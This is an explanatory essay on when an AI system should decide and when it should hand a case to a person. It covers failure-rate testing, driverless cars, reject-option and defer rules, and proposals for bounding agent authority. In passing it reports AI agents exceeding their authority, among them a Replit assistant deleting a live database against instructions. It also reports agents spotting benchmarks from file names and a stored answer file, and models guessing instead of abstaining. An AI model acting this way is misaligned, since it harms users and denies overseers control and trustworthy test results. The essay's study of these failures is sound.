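A firm may accept a few wrong refunds but not a leak of its customers' card details. It needs far more evidence to show that a serious failure is rare than to estimate an average. If a system fails with probability p on each case, its chance of handling n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A tester who sees no failures in 3/p independent cases can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p.

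| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed without a failure | Time at 200 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 41 years |

One failure during the test raises the number of test cases required from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and two raise it to 6.3/p. Someone must also examine every case closely enough to notice a failure. For refunds, that is tedious but possible. In a screening clinic, a specialist would have to re-examine patients the machine had cleared, and for pre-trial release, a court would have to wait for each case to finish.

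The test cases also have to resemble the cases the system will handle, which is hard to ensure once people start looking for its weaknesses. The system has to stay the same too. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability holds only for the exact configuration tested, so anyone who changes the model, instructions or tools has to test the affected parts again. Companies now replace their leading models every few months, so a firm that needs four years of clean results can't finish testing one before it is replaced.

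Industries with very strict targets don't rely on trials alone. The American aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. Showing this by trials alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aircraft makers instead analyse how each part can fail, test the parts, and add backups so that a single fault can't cause a crash. This works because engineers understand the parts and can predict most of the ways they break, which they can't yet do for the inside of a large neural network.

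The software around a neural network can limit which of the network's decisions take effect. For example, a payment system can block any refund above £50. The firm then needs trials only to estimate how many refunds of £50 or less will be wrong, and those errors are common enough to measure within days.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest example of a machine gaining authority over dangerous decisions through accumulated evidence. They repeatedly choose their speed and direction without a person's approval, and any of these choices could kill someone. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how much driving it would take to prove the cars safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/p rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with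 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

California authorized self-driving cars in steps, without waiting for strong evidence of their reliability. It first allowed cars with a safety driver, then tests with nobody at the wheel, and in August 2023 it let Waymo and Cruise offer paid rides at any hour in San Francisco. That October, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. A regulator that can withdraw permission quickly can reasonably grant it on weaker evidence, although the suspension came too late to protect the woman who was hurt.

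The evidence for Waymo is now much stronger. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the company's record over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers in the same cities. Their peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles*, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent, but the confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare.

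The researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason to treat the result carefully but not to dismiss it. The human crash rate is the hardest part of the comparison to estimate. Police never hear about many minor crashes, whereas Waymo must report its own, so the researchers adjusted the human figures upwards. Too large an adjustment would make the cars look safer than they are by comparison, but the gaps are wide enough that even a fairly large error wouldn't erase them. Insurance data also favour the cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

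For a regulator, the average human driver is closer to the right comparison than a careful one, since the cars replace trips by all sorts of drivers. Some people object that this standard is too low, because the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. A careful, sober driver might well do better than these figures suggest, and a careful passenger may want to know by how much.

The comparison can't show whether the fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would more likely than not cause none. We can reasonably expect fewer deaths from a fleet with far fewer serious injuries, but this is an inference from one kind of crash to another. The miles were also driven by many versions of the software, mostly on city streets, in cars that can request guidance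 from remote staff. They support letting this combination of software and staff drive in those conditions, but are weaker evidence for letting it drive on motorways in snow.

A system with a good average record can still repeat the same fault. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, some after the company had updated its software to prevent it. Because the cars share software, a fault can endanger children wherever the fleet drives, not just at one stop as a human driver's mistake would. But the company can also correct every car at once.

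Shared software can also make cars fail at the same time. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars asked remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and cars stood still at junctions. Each request was sensible, and the cars had handled single broken lights before. Millions of miles of driving under normal conditions would not have revealed this problem, because it arose only when many cars needed help at once.

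Few other decisions can produce evidence like this. Driving produces a huge number of similar situations, a crash is usually obvious at once, and human drivers provide a baseline. A laboratory that chooses a research direction every two years would need 600 years to collect 300 trials, and even then could rule out only failure rates above 1%.

### Keeping within set limits

A system can complete its tasks and still exceed its authority. If an agent settles a complaint by reading another customer's file, a test that measures only the result will count the complaint as solved. A separate test, with its own standard, is therefore needed to check whether the system stays within its limits.

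OpenAI applied such a standard in September 2026, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was authorised to act in. Despite heavy commercial pressure, OpenAI treated this fault as reason enough not to release the model, even if it performed well elsewhere.

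As AI systems become more capable, they may not always get better at staying within their rules and authority. Newer models in the Princeton study generally broke fewer rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke rules on 6% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5.5, though far more accurate than GPT-5.2, broke rules on 6.4% of tasks instead of 5.1%. With so few tasks, that difference may be chance. Still, at a rate of 6.4%, a shop with 10,000 refund requests would have about 640 breaches, and the most common breach across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Pan and colleagues also describe experiments in which agents passed work down a chain of other agents. In some of these, longer chains completed more tasks but also exceeded their authority more often.

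Instructions alone can't guarantee that a system stays within its limits. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. An assistant without permission to delete the database can't do so, however it interprets its instructions.

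Permissions can't express every limit. A firm can cap refunds in software, but it is harder to write a program that stops an agent from misleading a customer or taking on work nobody asked for. For limits like these, the firm depends on the agent's behaviour and has to test it. The tests must give the agent opportunities to overstep, preferably where overstepping would help it finish the task, because a clean record is weak evidence if the agent had nothing to gain from a breach.

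The agent should also not be able to tell that it is being tested. The Princeton team found that file names had revealed to its agents which benchmark they were working on, and that a stored file contained the answers. The team fixed both problems before publishing its final results. Even a well-designed test is limited by the 3/p rule, since 300 opportunities without a breach show only that the rate is probably below 1%. An agent that handles 200 cases a day could still commit nearly two breaches a day.

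## When a machine should decide and when it should hand over

Whether an agent should have authority to decide depends on how often it makes mistakes, how much harm a mistake does, how often a person would make one, and what the person's time costs. An agent that makes two mistakes a day might be acceptable in a shop but not in a clinic. Decision theory combines these four quantities into simple rules, and most of the difficulty lies in estimating the quantities accurately.

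### Comparing expected costs

Take one decision situation, such as refund requests. Let p be the share of cases that the machine gets right and q the share that a person gets right. Let L be the average loss from a wrong decision, and let c_m and c_h be what it costs the machine and the person to make one decision. The expected cost per case is then

machine: c_m + (1 − p)L

person: c_h + (1 − q)L

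The machine should decide if its total is lower, which means that

L(q − p) < c_h − c_m

The left side is the extra loss from the machine's lower accuracy, and the right side is the money it saves. In an invented example, a clerk gets 99% of refunds right at £4 each, and a machine gets 97% right at 5p each. The machine saves £3.95 per request but is two percentage points less accurate, so the machine and the clerk cost the same when L = 3.95/0.02 = £197.50. Including expected mistakes, a request for the £40 kettle costs £1.25 with the machine and £4.40 with the clerk, while a request for a £900 laptop costs £27.05 with the machine and £13 with the clerk. The shop should therefore let the machine decide refunds below £197.50 and give larger ones to the clerk.

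The break-even point is sensitive to the machine's accuracy, and falls to about £99 if p is really 95%. The rule also assumes that the machine's mistakes are no worse than the clerk's. If the clerk's mistakes cost £40 each on average, the machine's could cost up to £145 each before the clerk became the better choice. An agent that sometimes refunds ten times the price could exceed that. L should also include losses to other people, because a shop that counts only its own money will treat a wrongly refused refund as a gain.

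If the machine is cheaper and at least as accurate as the person, it is the better choice by the formula, however large L is. Anyone who still wants a person to decide needs a reason the formula doesn't include.

### Catching errors before they do harm

An organisation can catch and undo some mistakes before they do harm. If it does this for the same share s of the machine's mistakes and the person's, the expected loss per mistake falls from L to (1 − s)L, ignoring the cost of the checks. With s = 0.9, the break-even point for refunds rises from £197.50 to £1,975.

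The share of mistakes that are caught in time and undone, s, depends on both checkability and reversibility. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists the two separately among the characteristics of a task that should affect who does it. If a shop detects 90% of mistakes in time and can undo half of those, s is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. For misdirected emails, s is zero even if the shop notices each one as soon as the agent has sent it, because the shop can't take the email back.

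A good check can make up for a less accurate machine. If a program compares each refund with the order record and catches 80% of the machine's mistakes, the rate of harmful errors falls from 3% to 0.6%, which is below the clerk's 1%. The same program could usually check the clerk's decisions too, so the shop should consider that before crediting the machine with the improvement.

### Chow's rule for single cases

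The expected-cost rule covers a whole class of decisions, but a machine can also decide the easy cases and hand over the hard ones. Engineers who study this call it classification with rejection. C. K. Chow published the standard rule for it in 1970, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits him with the underlying model, in which both errors and handovers have a cost.

Let x be the machine's probability of being right on a particular case. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − x)L. Handing over costs c, on the assumption that the person is always right. The machine should therefore act only if

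x ≥ 1 − c/L

If handing a case over costs £4, the machine needs to be 90% confident to decide a £40 refund itself, 99% for £400 and 99.9% for £4,000. If a mistake costs £4 or less, the machine should always decide. The cost of handing over can also vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) includes this variation in the rule. If asking a clerk at night costs £12, the threshold for the £40 refund falls to 70%.

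A machine that hands some decisions to a person can do better than either working alone. In an invented example, a shop receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,000 are easy and 1,000 are hard. The machine gets 99.5% of the easy ones and 74.5% of the hard ones right, or 97% overall. Clerks get 95% of the hard ones right and 99% overall. Each mistake costs £40.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Total cost |
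|---|---|---|
| Clerks decide everything | 100 | £44,000 |
| Machine decides everything | 300 | £12,500 |
| Machine hands over the 1,000 hard requests | 95 | £8,300 |

The mixed arrangement makes about as few mistakes as the clerks do alone, at less than a fifth of the cost. The clerks in this example sometimes make mistakes on the cases they receive, whereas Chow's rule assumes they are always right. If the person would get a case right with probability q, the threshold falls to q − c/L, which is 85% for the hard requests. Here q is the person's accuracy on the cases the machine hands over, which is probably lower than their usual accuracy because those cases tend to be harder.

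### What overconfidence does to the rule

Chow's rule requires the machine's true probability of being right, but the machine supplies only an estimate. Suppose the machine in the example reports 95% confidence on the hard requests but gets only 74.5% of them right. All of them pass the 90% threshold, so it hands none over and the total cost goes back up to £12,500. The shop may not notice, because the machine still appears to be applying the rule.

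Overconfidence does the most damage when the stakes are high, because the threshold for acting is then close to certainty. A machine that reports 99.9% confidence and is right 99% of the time is off by less than one percentage point. But if a mistake costs £4,000, letting the machine decide has an expected loss of £40, ten times the cost of asking a clerk.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and handovers when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer. A clinic could then demand more confidence before clearing a patient than before referring one. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the probabilities "impossible in practice".

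A simpler fix is to adjust the machine's stated confidence to match its results. If it has been right 80% of the time when it reported 95% confidence, the shop can read 95% as 80%. But recalibration can't make the machine's confidence any better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which several agents in the Princeton tests did poorly. If a machine reports 95% for every case, the corrected figure will also be the same for every case, so the machine will still hand over either all of them or none.

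*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to decide when a machine should hand over without estimating the probability that it is right. If the machine should act only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, the method has to determine only whether the probability is above or below 80%. For a yes-or-no question, the team trains two classifiers on the same cases. One is penalized more for a wrong "yes", so it answers "yes" only when the evidence is strong, while the other is penalized more for a wrong "no". The system acts if the two agree and hands over if they disagree. The method performed well in the team's experiments, but someone has to set the penalty for a handover before training.

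An organisation that can't estimate L can set a different target. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues note, some methods fix the accuracy required on the cases the machine decides and hand over as few others as possible. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* instead limits how many cases the machine may hand over, which suits a clinic whose specialists can see only 50 extra patients a week. Either choice still implies a value for L. For example, a shop that tolerates one wrong decision in 100 and pays £4 per handover is acting as if a mistake cost about £400.

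### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold depends only on how well the machine is likely to do, but the decision to hand over should also depend on how well the person would do. Suppose a program is 85% accurate on blurred eye images and specialists are 80% accurate. On another kind of image, the program is 92% accurate and specialists are 99% accurate. A 90% threshold would send the blurred images to the specialists and leave the others to the program, so the less accurate of the two would decide in both cases.

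In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed a method called learning to defer. They trained a model using a record of another decision-maker's choices, so that it learned to hand over the cases where that decision-maker would do better. In tests with simulated decision-makers, the combined decisions could be more accurate and fairer than when the model considered only its own uncertainty.

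Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave the idea a firmer mathematical basis in 2020. Their model has one extra answer, "defer", which passes the case to an expert. Training rewards the correct answer, and also rewards "defer" whenever the expert got that case right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best division of cases between the model and the expert.

The data are hard to get because the developer needs many cases with both the true answer and the decision the expert made without help. The record of the expert's decisions can also become outdated once the system is in use. A specialist who used to see a mixture of images now sees only difficult ones, perhaps with a note that the program was uncertain, and may do better or worse than before. If the specialist leaves, the clinic has a system trained to work with someone who is no longer there.

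Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, offer a guarantee even if the machine's confidence is badly calibrated. A developer sets aside, say, 999 past cases with known answers. For each case, the developer scores how poorly the true answer fitted the model's output, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it, and then notes the 950th-lowest score. For a new case, the method keeps every answer that scores no higher than this. The answers it keeps will include the true one at least 95% of the time, provided new cases resemble the old ones. If a single answer remains, the machine acts. Otherwise it hands over.

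The 95% guarantee is an average over all cases, including those the machine hands over. Suppose that for 60% of patients the method keeps both "refer" and "clear". It can't be wrong about these patients, so all the errors fall among the other 40%, where the error rate can reach 5/40, or 12.5%. Before letting the machine decide, a clinic should therefore measure the error rate among the cases it would decide, rather than rely on the 95% guarantee.

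### Why language models guess

A language model can hand over a question by answering "I don't know", but models often guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. One was SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, where an agent that passes a bug to a human programmer scores zero, the same as one that submits a broken repair.

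Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability x of being right then expects to score

x − (1 − x) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if x is greater than t. This gives the same threshold as Chow's rule when t = 1 − c/L. For the £40 refund, t is 90% and the penalty is 9 points. The shop's own costs have the same ratio. A correct decision by the machine saves the £4 it would have cost to ask a clerk, and a wrong one costs £36 more than asking would have, or nine times as much. A company could therefore test a model with a penalty that matches its own costs.

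The proof that this kind of grading rewards guessing is trivial, as the researchers acknowledge, and the survey of benchmarks shows convincingly how tests work. The claim that changing the grading would make models guess much less is still a prediction, because the paper doesn't compare models trained under the two kinds of grading. The claim also depends on developers training models to do well on the leading benchmarks, which is plausible.

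Training also affects calibration more directly. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its first stage of training, but reinforcement learning then made its calibration worse, according to OpenAI data that Kalai and colleagues reprint. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes a trade-off in which later training reduces false statements but worsens calibration. Several newer models were better calibrated in the Princeton tests, so the damage is not inevitable.

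False statements aren't inevitable either. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fresh from the first stage of training will get a certain share of arbitrary facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear there only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But a program that looks up a fixed list of answers, and otherwise says "I don't know", never makes anything up, though it isn't very useful. How often a system should hand over is therefore partly a choice, which the organisation using it can base on its own costs.

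### Unfamiliar cases

All of these methods learn from past cases, so they are weakest on cases unlike those. If a clinic buys a new camera that gives images a slightly different tint, a program may misread them with full confidence. Recalibration won't help, because it relies on results from the old camera, and the conformal guarantee no longer applies. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in the training data and that some models get wrong.

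People have this weakness too, but they often notice that something is odd. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, points out that people say "I don't know", ask for help, and hedge in ways their colleagues have learned to interpret. Current AI systems write almost as fluently without good grounds as with them, and the confidence they express is only loosely related to their reliability.

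An organisation can guard against some unfamiliar cases without relying on the machine's confidence. It can list the conditions under which it has tested the system, such as camera models and patients' age groups, and have ordinary software hand any case outside them to a person. This catches only the differences that someone thought to list. To catch others, the organisation can have a person check a random sample of the machine's confident decisions. If the machine starts making confident mistakes, these checks will eventually reveal them, although some patients may have been harmed by then.

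### Proposals for bounding authority

The rules so far assume that the machine has the same objective as the organisation and makes one kind of choice. Four recent proposals cover more complicated arrangements. All four would make authority depend on the task, but they use different criteria to set its limits.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the expected-cost calculation to agents whose aims differ from those of the person delegating. The calculation takes into account how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and what options and situations are open to it. The paper proves that someone should let an agent handle every possible decision only under extreme conditions. If the two share values, the person must trust the agent's expectations completely, and if their values may differ,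 the two must be almost perfectly aligned. But for a particular kind of decision, a better-informed agent can be worth using even if its aims differ somewhat.

One of Herrmann and colleagues' examples supports this less well than they claim. Alice may open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. She would lose $12.50 on average, so she leaves it closed. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before choosing for her, but he dislikes risk more than she does. Across the twelve equally likely cases, his choices earn her about $23 on average. Herrmann and colleagues have her pay Bob $50 and conclude that she should still delegate, but their scoring method doesn't measure her expected payoff, which would be a loss of about $27. With a fee of $20 she would gain about $3, so the general point still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

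A machine is harder to compare with a person when it has wider access. A refund agent with access to every customer's account may face choices that a clerk never does, and a test on ordinary refunds would be weak evidence of how well it handles them. Herrmann and colleagues also simulated someone learning by trial and error whether to delegate, whose choices tended towards the best policy. They add that such learning is less useful as the stakes rise, since each trial can lead to a large loss.

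Tomašev and colleagues first consider whether anyone can verify the work. If a task is too subjective or complex to verify, they would divide it into parts until someone can verify each one. A mistake that can be undone may lead to an automatic retry, but failure in a critical and irreversible task should stop the work or bring in a person. An agent can have standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks. For high-stakes tasks, it gets access only for the duration of the task, sometimes with a person's approval. If it hands part of its work to another agent, it can pass on only the permissions needed for that part.

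Dividing the work suits a large software project better than a research programme. A laboratory can check each experiment and calculation, but those checks won't show whether the question was worth two years of work. Dividing a task can also hide difficulties in how its parts fit together.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines authority as a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that the organisation has approved in advance. An action falls inside the envelope if the agent has understood the request, is using permitted evidence, is following a permitted procedure, and has the authority to act. If an employee's meeting moves, for example, an agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin for up to $200 more, but it must ask about anything else. Inside the envelope, it places a hold on the fare instead of buying the ticket, so its mistakes are easy to undo.

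The agent is often unsure whether the conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb require a minimum probability that all four do. This minimum rises with the severity of the action, much as Chow's threshold rises with L. Requiring all four together is stricter than requiring each separately, because if each holds with 98% probability and they are independent, all four hold only 92% of the time. Armesto and Kolb also observe that steps which are acceptable one by one can be unacceptable together. For example, a company may let someone draft a payment or approve one, but not both.

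*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) offers office teams a procedure for deciding how independently an AI may work on a task. The team rates how well structured the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has performed on that kind of task before. A matrix converts the ratings into one of four tiers, from assisting a person to working independently within limits, or bars the AI from the task. Moving up a tier takes at least three, five or eight work cycles, depending on the tier. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can trigger it.

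Making demotion faster than promotion is sensible, because people under pressure tend to delegate more and more to the AI. But counting cycles is a weak test of rare failures. If a team handles 20 tasks per cycle, eight clean cycles amount to 160 tasks, which can rule out only failure rates above about 2%. The matrix also never compares the AI with a person. If an error would have serious consequences, the AI can't rise above the second tier, in which a person reviews everything, even if it makes far fewer mistakes than the reviewer.

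| Proposal | What sets the limit on authority | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Herrmann and colleagues | Expected value, given accuracy, values and reach | Invented examples and preliminary simulations |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Whether someone can verify and undo the work | None; a conceptual proposal |
| Armesto and Kolb | Probability that an action meets four conditions | None; the paper reports no new data |
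| Bara | Ratings of the task and the AI's record on it | One imagined scenario about a software team |

None of the four has been tested in a working organisation. Bara describes his thresholds as reasoned estimates that still need data, but Armesto and Kolb define measures that a trial could use. One is the share of unauthorised actions that the agent carried out without asking. Another is the share of handovers in which human review changed the outcome or confirmed that the action needed approval. A company that recorded both would find out whether its agent asks too rarely or too often.

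### The four decisions

Applying the rules requires knowing how accurate the machine and the person are, how much harm an error causes, and how many errors someone catches in time. How much of this information is available varies greatly among the four decisions introduced at the start.

| Decision | Accuracy of machine and person | Loss from an error | Errors caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Measurable within days | Mostly the price of the item | Many |
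| Eye referral | Measurable if specialists re-examine patients | Rough, and very different for the two kinds of error | Some, at the next screening |
| Pre-trial release | Measurable only for released defendants | Depends on a value judgment | Few |
| Research direction | No usable figure | Budget known, lost opportunity unknown | Few, unless trials are short |

With the invented figures above, the machine should decide refunds up to £197.50 and hand over any £40 request on which its confidence is below 90%. After a few weeks, a shop can replace all these figures with its own data. Until then, it can set a lower cap, such as £50, which would be right even if the machine's accuracy were only 92%. All four proposals would allow the machine this much authority.

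A single accuracy figure is misleading for eye referrals, because missing a case is much worse than referring someone needlessly. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that 500 of 10,000 patients need a specialist. The machine finds 95% of them and correctly clears 90% of the others, at £1 per patient. Human graders find 90% and correctly clear 95%, at £10 per patient. A needless referral costs £300 and a missed case costs £20,000.

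| | Machine | Human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 90.3% | 94.8% |
| Missed cases | 25 | 50 |
| Needless referrals | 950 | 475 |
| Total cost | £795,000 | £1,242,500 |

The machine makes nearly twice as many mistakes, but costs a third less because it misses half as many cases. Nobody knows exactly what it costs to lose part of one's sight, but the clinic can decide without an exact figure. The two options cost the same if a missed case costs £2,100, and almost anyone would put the figure far higher. When an input is hard to estimate, it often helps to calculate the value at which the decision would change and ask whether the true value could plausibly be on the other side.

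The number of missed cases is harder to measure. The machine clears 8,575 patients, of whom 25 need treatment, so a random sample of 1,000 of them would contain only about three missed cases. The clinic would need several such samples for a good estimate. If the results held up, the expected-cost rule would let the machine clear patients on its own, while Bara's matrix would still require a person to review every image. The matrix is safer while the clinic has little data. Once the clinic has good data, following the matrix would mean paying people to check images that the machine reads better than they do.

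A court deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial must weigh the harm of jail, J, which includes the harm to the defendant, against the harm of a missed hearing, M. Releasing someone who will miss court with probability r has an expected harm of rM, so the court should jail the defendant only if r is greater than J/M. Among the riskiest 1% of defendants in the New York bail study, about 56% of those whom judges released missed court. Under this rule, the court would jail the whole group if jail is half as bad as a missed hearing, but release them all if it is 60% as bad. Past cases cannot determine which ratio is right, and including the risk of violence adds another value that someone has to choose.

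The court may not need to settle the ratio for every defendant. If everyone agrees that jail is at least a fifth as bad as a missed hearing, the rule releases anyone with a risk below 20%, whatever the exact ratio. A program could release these people automatically if their risk of violence were also very low, and leave the rest to a judge. But because of the selective-labels problem, the risk estimates are least certain for the kinds of people whom judges usually jail, so a cautious court would give those cases to a judge even when the estimated risk was low.

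Suppose a laboratory head is choosing a research direction for a two-year project that costs £1 million. A wrong choice would waste all of it, and letting a machine choose would save £20,000 of the head's time. With these invented figures, the machine should choose only if its rate of right choices is less than two percentage points below the head's. If each is right about half the time, measuring a gap that small would take roughly 4,800 decisions by each of them, or 9,600 years at one decision every two years. It is also unclear what would count as a right decision.

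Without usable inputs, the rule is no basis for giving the machine authority. We can't use it to show that the head chooses well either, but the head already has the job and can explain the choice to the people who have to carry it out.

The calculation changes for short trials, since two weeks of the same group's time cost about £19,000. If letting the machine pick a trial saves £2,000 of the head's time, the machine can be up to ten percentage points worse than the head and still be worth using. A laboratory could let the machine choose trials within a fixed budget and compare the results with those of trials the head chose. Over a few years, this might produce the first real evidence about the machine's judgment.

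## Whether some decisions should stay with people at any level of capability

Suppose the laboratory ran such trials for many years and the machine's choices were better than the head's. The expected-cost rule would then favour letting the machine choose. Some people would accept the results and still object, because they think this kind of choice belongs to people. They want it to be a reserved decision, meaning one that a rule keeps for people however capable the machine is. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several reasons for reserving decisions, and some would remain much stronger than others if a machine were more accurate than any person.

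### Judgement and calculation

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could one day treat patients. This alarmed Weizenbaum, who became a critic of his own field and published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) describes it as a book about the immorality of giving computers work that only people ought to do. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn't do*, gives law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as examples.

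In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, he held that deciding is a computation that someone could eventually program, while choosing is a product of judgement. He argued that computers should never make important choices, even if artificial intelligence proves possible, because they will always lack the compassion and wisdom those choices require.

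This argument combines a claim that machines can't judge with a claim that they shouldn't. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had defended the first claim since 1965. He argued that expertise is mostly know-how. A skilled person sizes up a situation against a background of bodily and cultural experience that nobody can write down as rules. Dreyfus held that computers can only apply explicit rules to explicit facts, so they can't have this kind of expertise.

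Dreyfus was right about the early research. Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, and Dreyfus correctly said this would not happen. Critics often count chess among Dreyfus's mistakes, especially since he lost a game to a program, but he protested that he had never said a computer would be unable to play. He was more clearly wrong in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which classed translating ordinary language in context and recognising varied, distorted patterns as activities no program could handle. Programs now do both. He was probably right that nobody could write down the rules, but neural networks learn from examples instead.

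In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished judgement from "reckoning", his term for what present systems do. Judgement, in his sense, also requires a commitment to getting the world right, which only someone to whom the world matters can have. A program that reads retinal photographs doesn't care whether the patient goes blind. Smith concluded that we should not rely on reckoning where a situation calls for judgement, though he did not claim that no machine could ever have judgement.

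One objection to Smith is that a patient loses nothing if an indifferent program makes better referrals than a caring specialist. Smith's defenders can reply that people who care will notice when a case no longer fits the usual pattern, for example after a clinic buys a new camera. This is a good reason for caution today, but it is a claim about performance, so it will weaken if machines get better at noticing unfamiliar cases.

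In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) separates questions of fact from questions of value. He would accept a machine's cancer diagnosis if it were more accurate than a doctor's, but he expects people to keep deciding immigration policy because it has no single right answer. Keith Douglas, a reader, asked what we should do when someone claims that a system is better at some ethical matter, and pointed out that people used to regard grandmaster chess as exclusively human. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone agrees on who has won a game of chess. Before anyone could show that a machine was better at immigration policy, people would have to agree on what counts as better.

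Weizenbaum argued that machines shouldn't judge even if they are able to. He complained that the computer scientist John McCarthy had misread his book as mainly about what computers can't do. But his tests for which projects to reject were very broad. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, quotes two of them: a project should be rejected if it would disgust every civilised person, or if it would have irreversible side effects that are not entirely foreseeable. Weizenbaum thought the second test ruled out automatic speech recognition, which billions of people now have on their phones. It would also have ruled out the printing press.

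Weizenbaum also opposed putting computers into roles that depend on respect and understanding between people, and this narrower view is more plausible. A patient in therapy may want to be understood by someone, and a program that produced better advice would not provide that. Better machines don't weaken this argument, but it applies only where the relationship is part of what the person wants, which is rarely the case when someone requests a refund.

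### Hard choices

Some choices may have no best answer for a machine to find. In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang calls a choice hard if the options can be compared but neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Examples include choosing between becoming a doctor and becoming an architect, or between living in the country and living in the city. Each option is better in some respects, and the two are very different in kind but about as good overall.

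Bryce Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes parity from equality with Chang's example of a diner who has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and finds neither tastier. If the two were exactly equal, an improvement to the pie, such as whipped cream, would make the diner prefer it to the sorbet. But the diner may prefer the pie with cream to the plain pie and still not prefer it to the sorbet, in which case the pie and the sorbet were not equal.

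Goodman builds an argument about machines on this:

1. Some options are on a par.
2. A utility function, which gives each option a single number, can't represent parity.
3. Machine learning needs an objective function, which also reduces results to a single number.
4. Machine learning therefore can't settle hard choices.

The second step follows from arithmetic. Let u be the function. Since neither dessert is better, u(pie) = u(sorbet). Cream improves the pie, so u(pie with cream) > u(pie) = u(sorbet). But the diner doesn't prefer the pie with cream to the sorbet, so no such function describes the diner's preferences.

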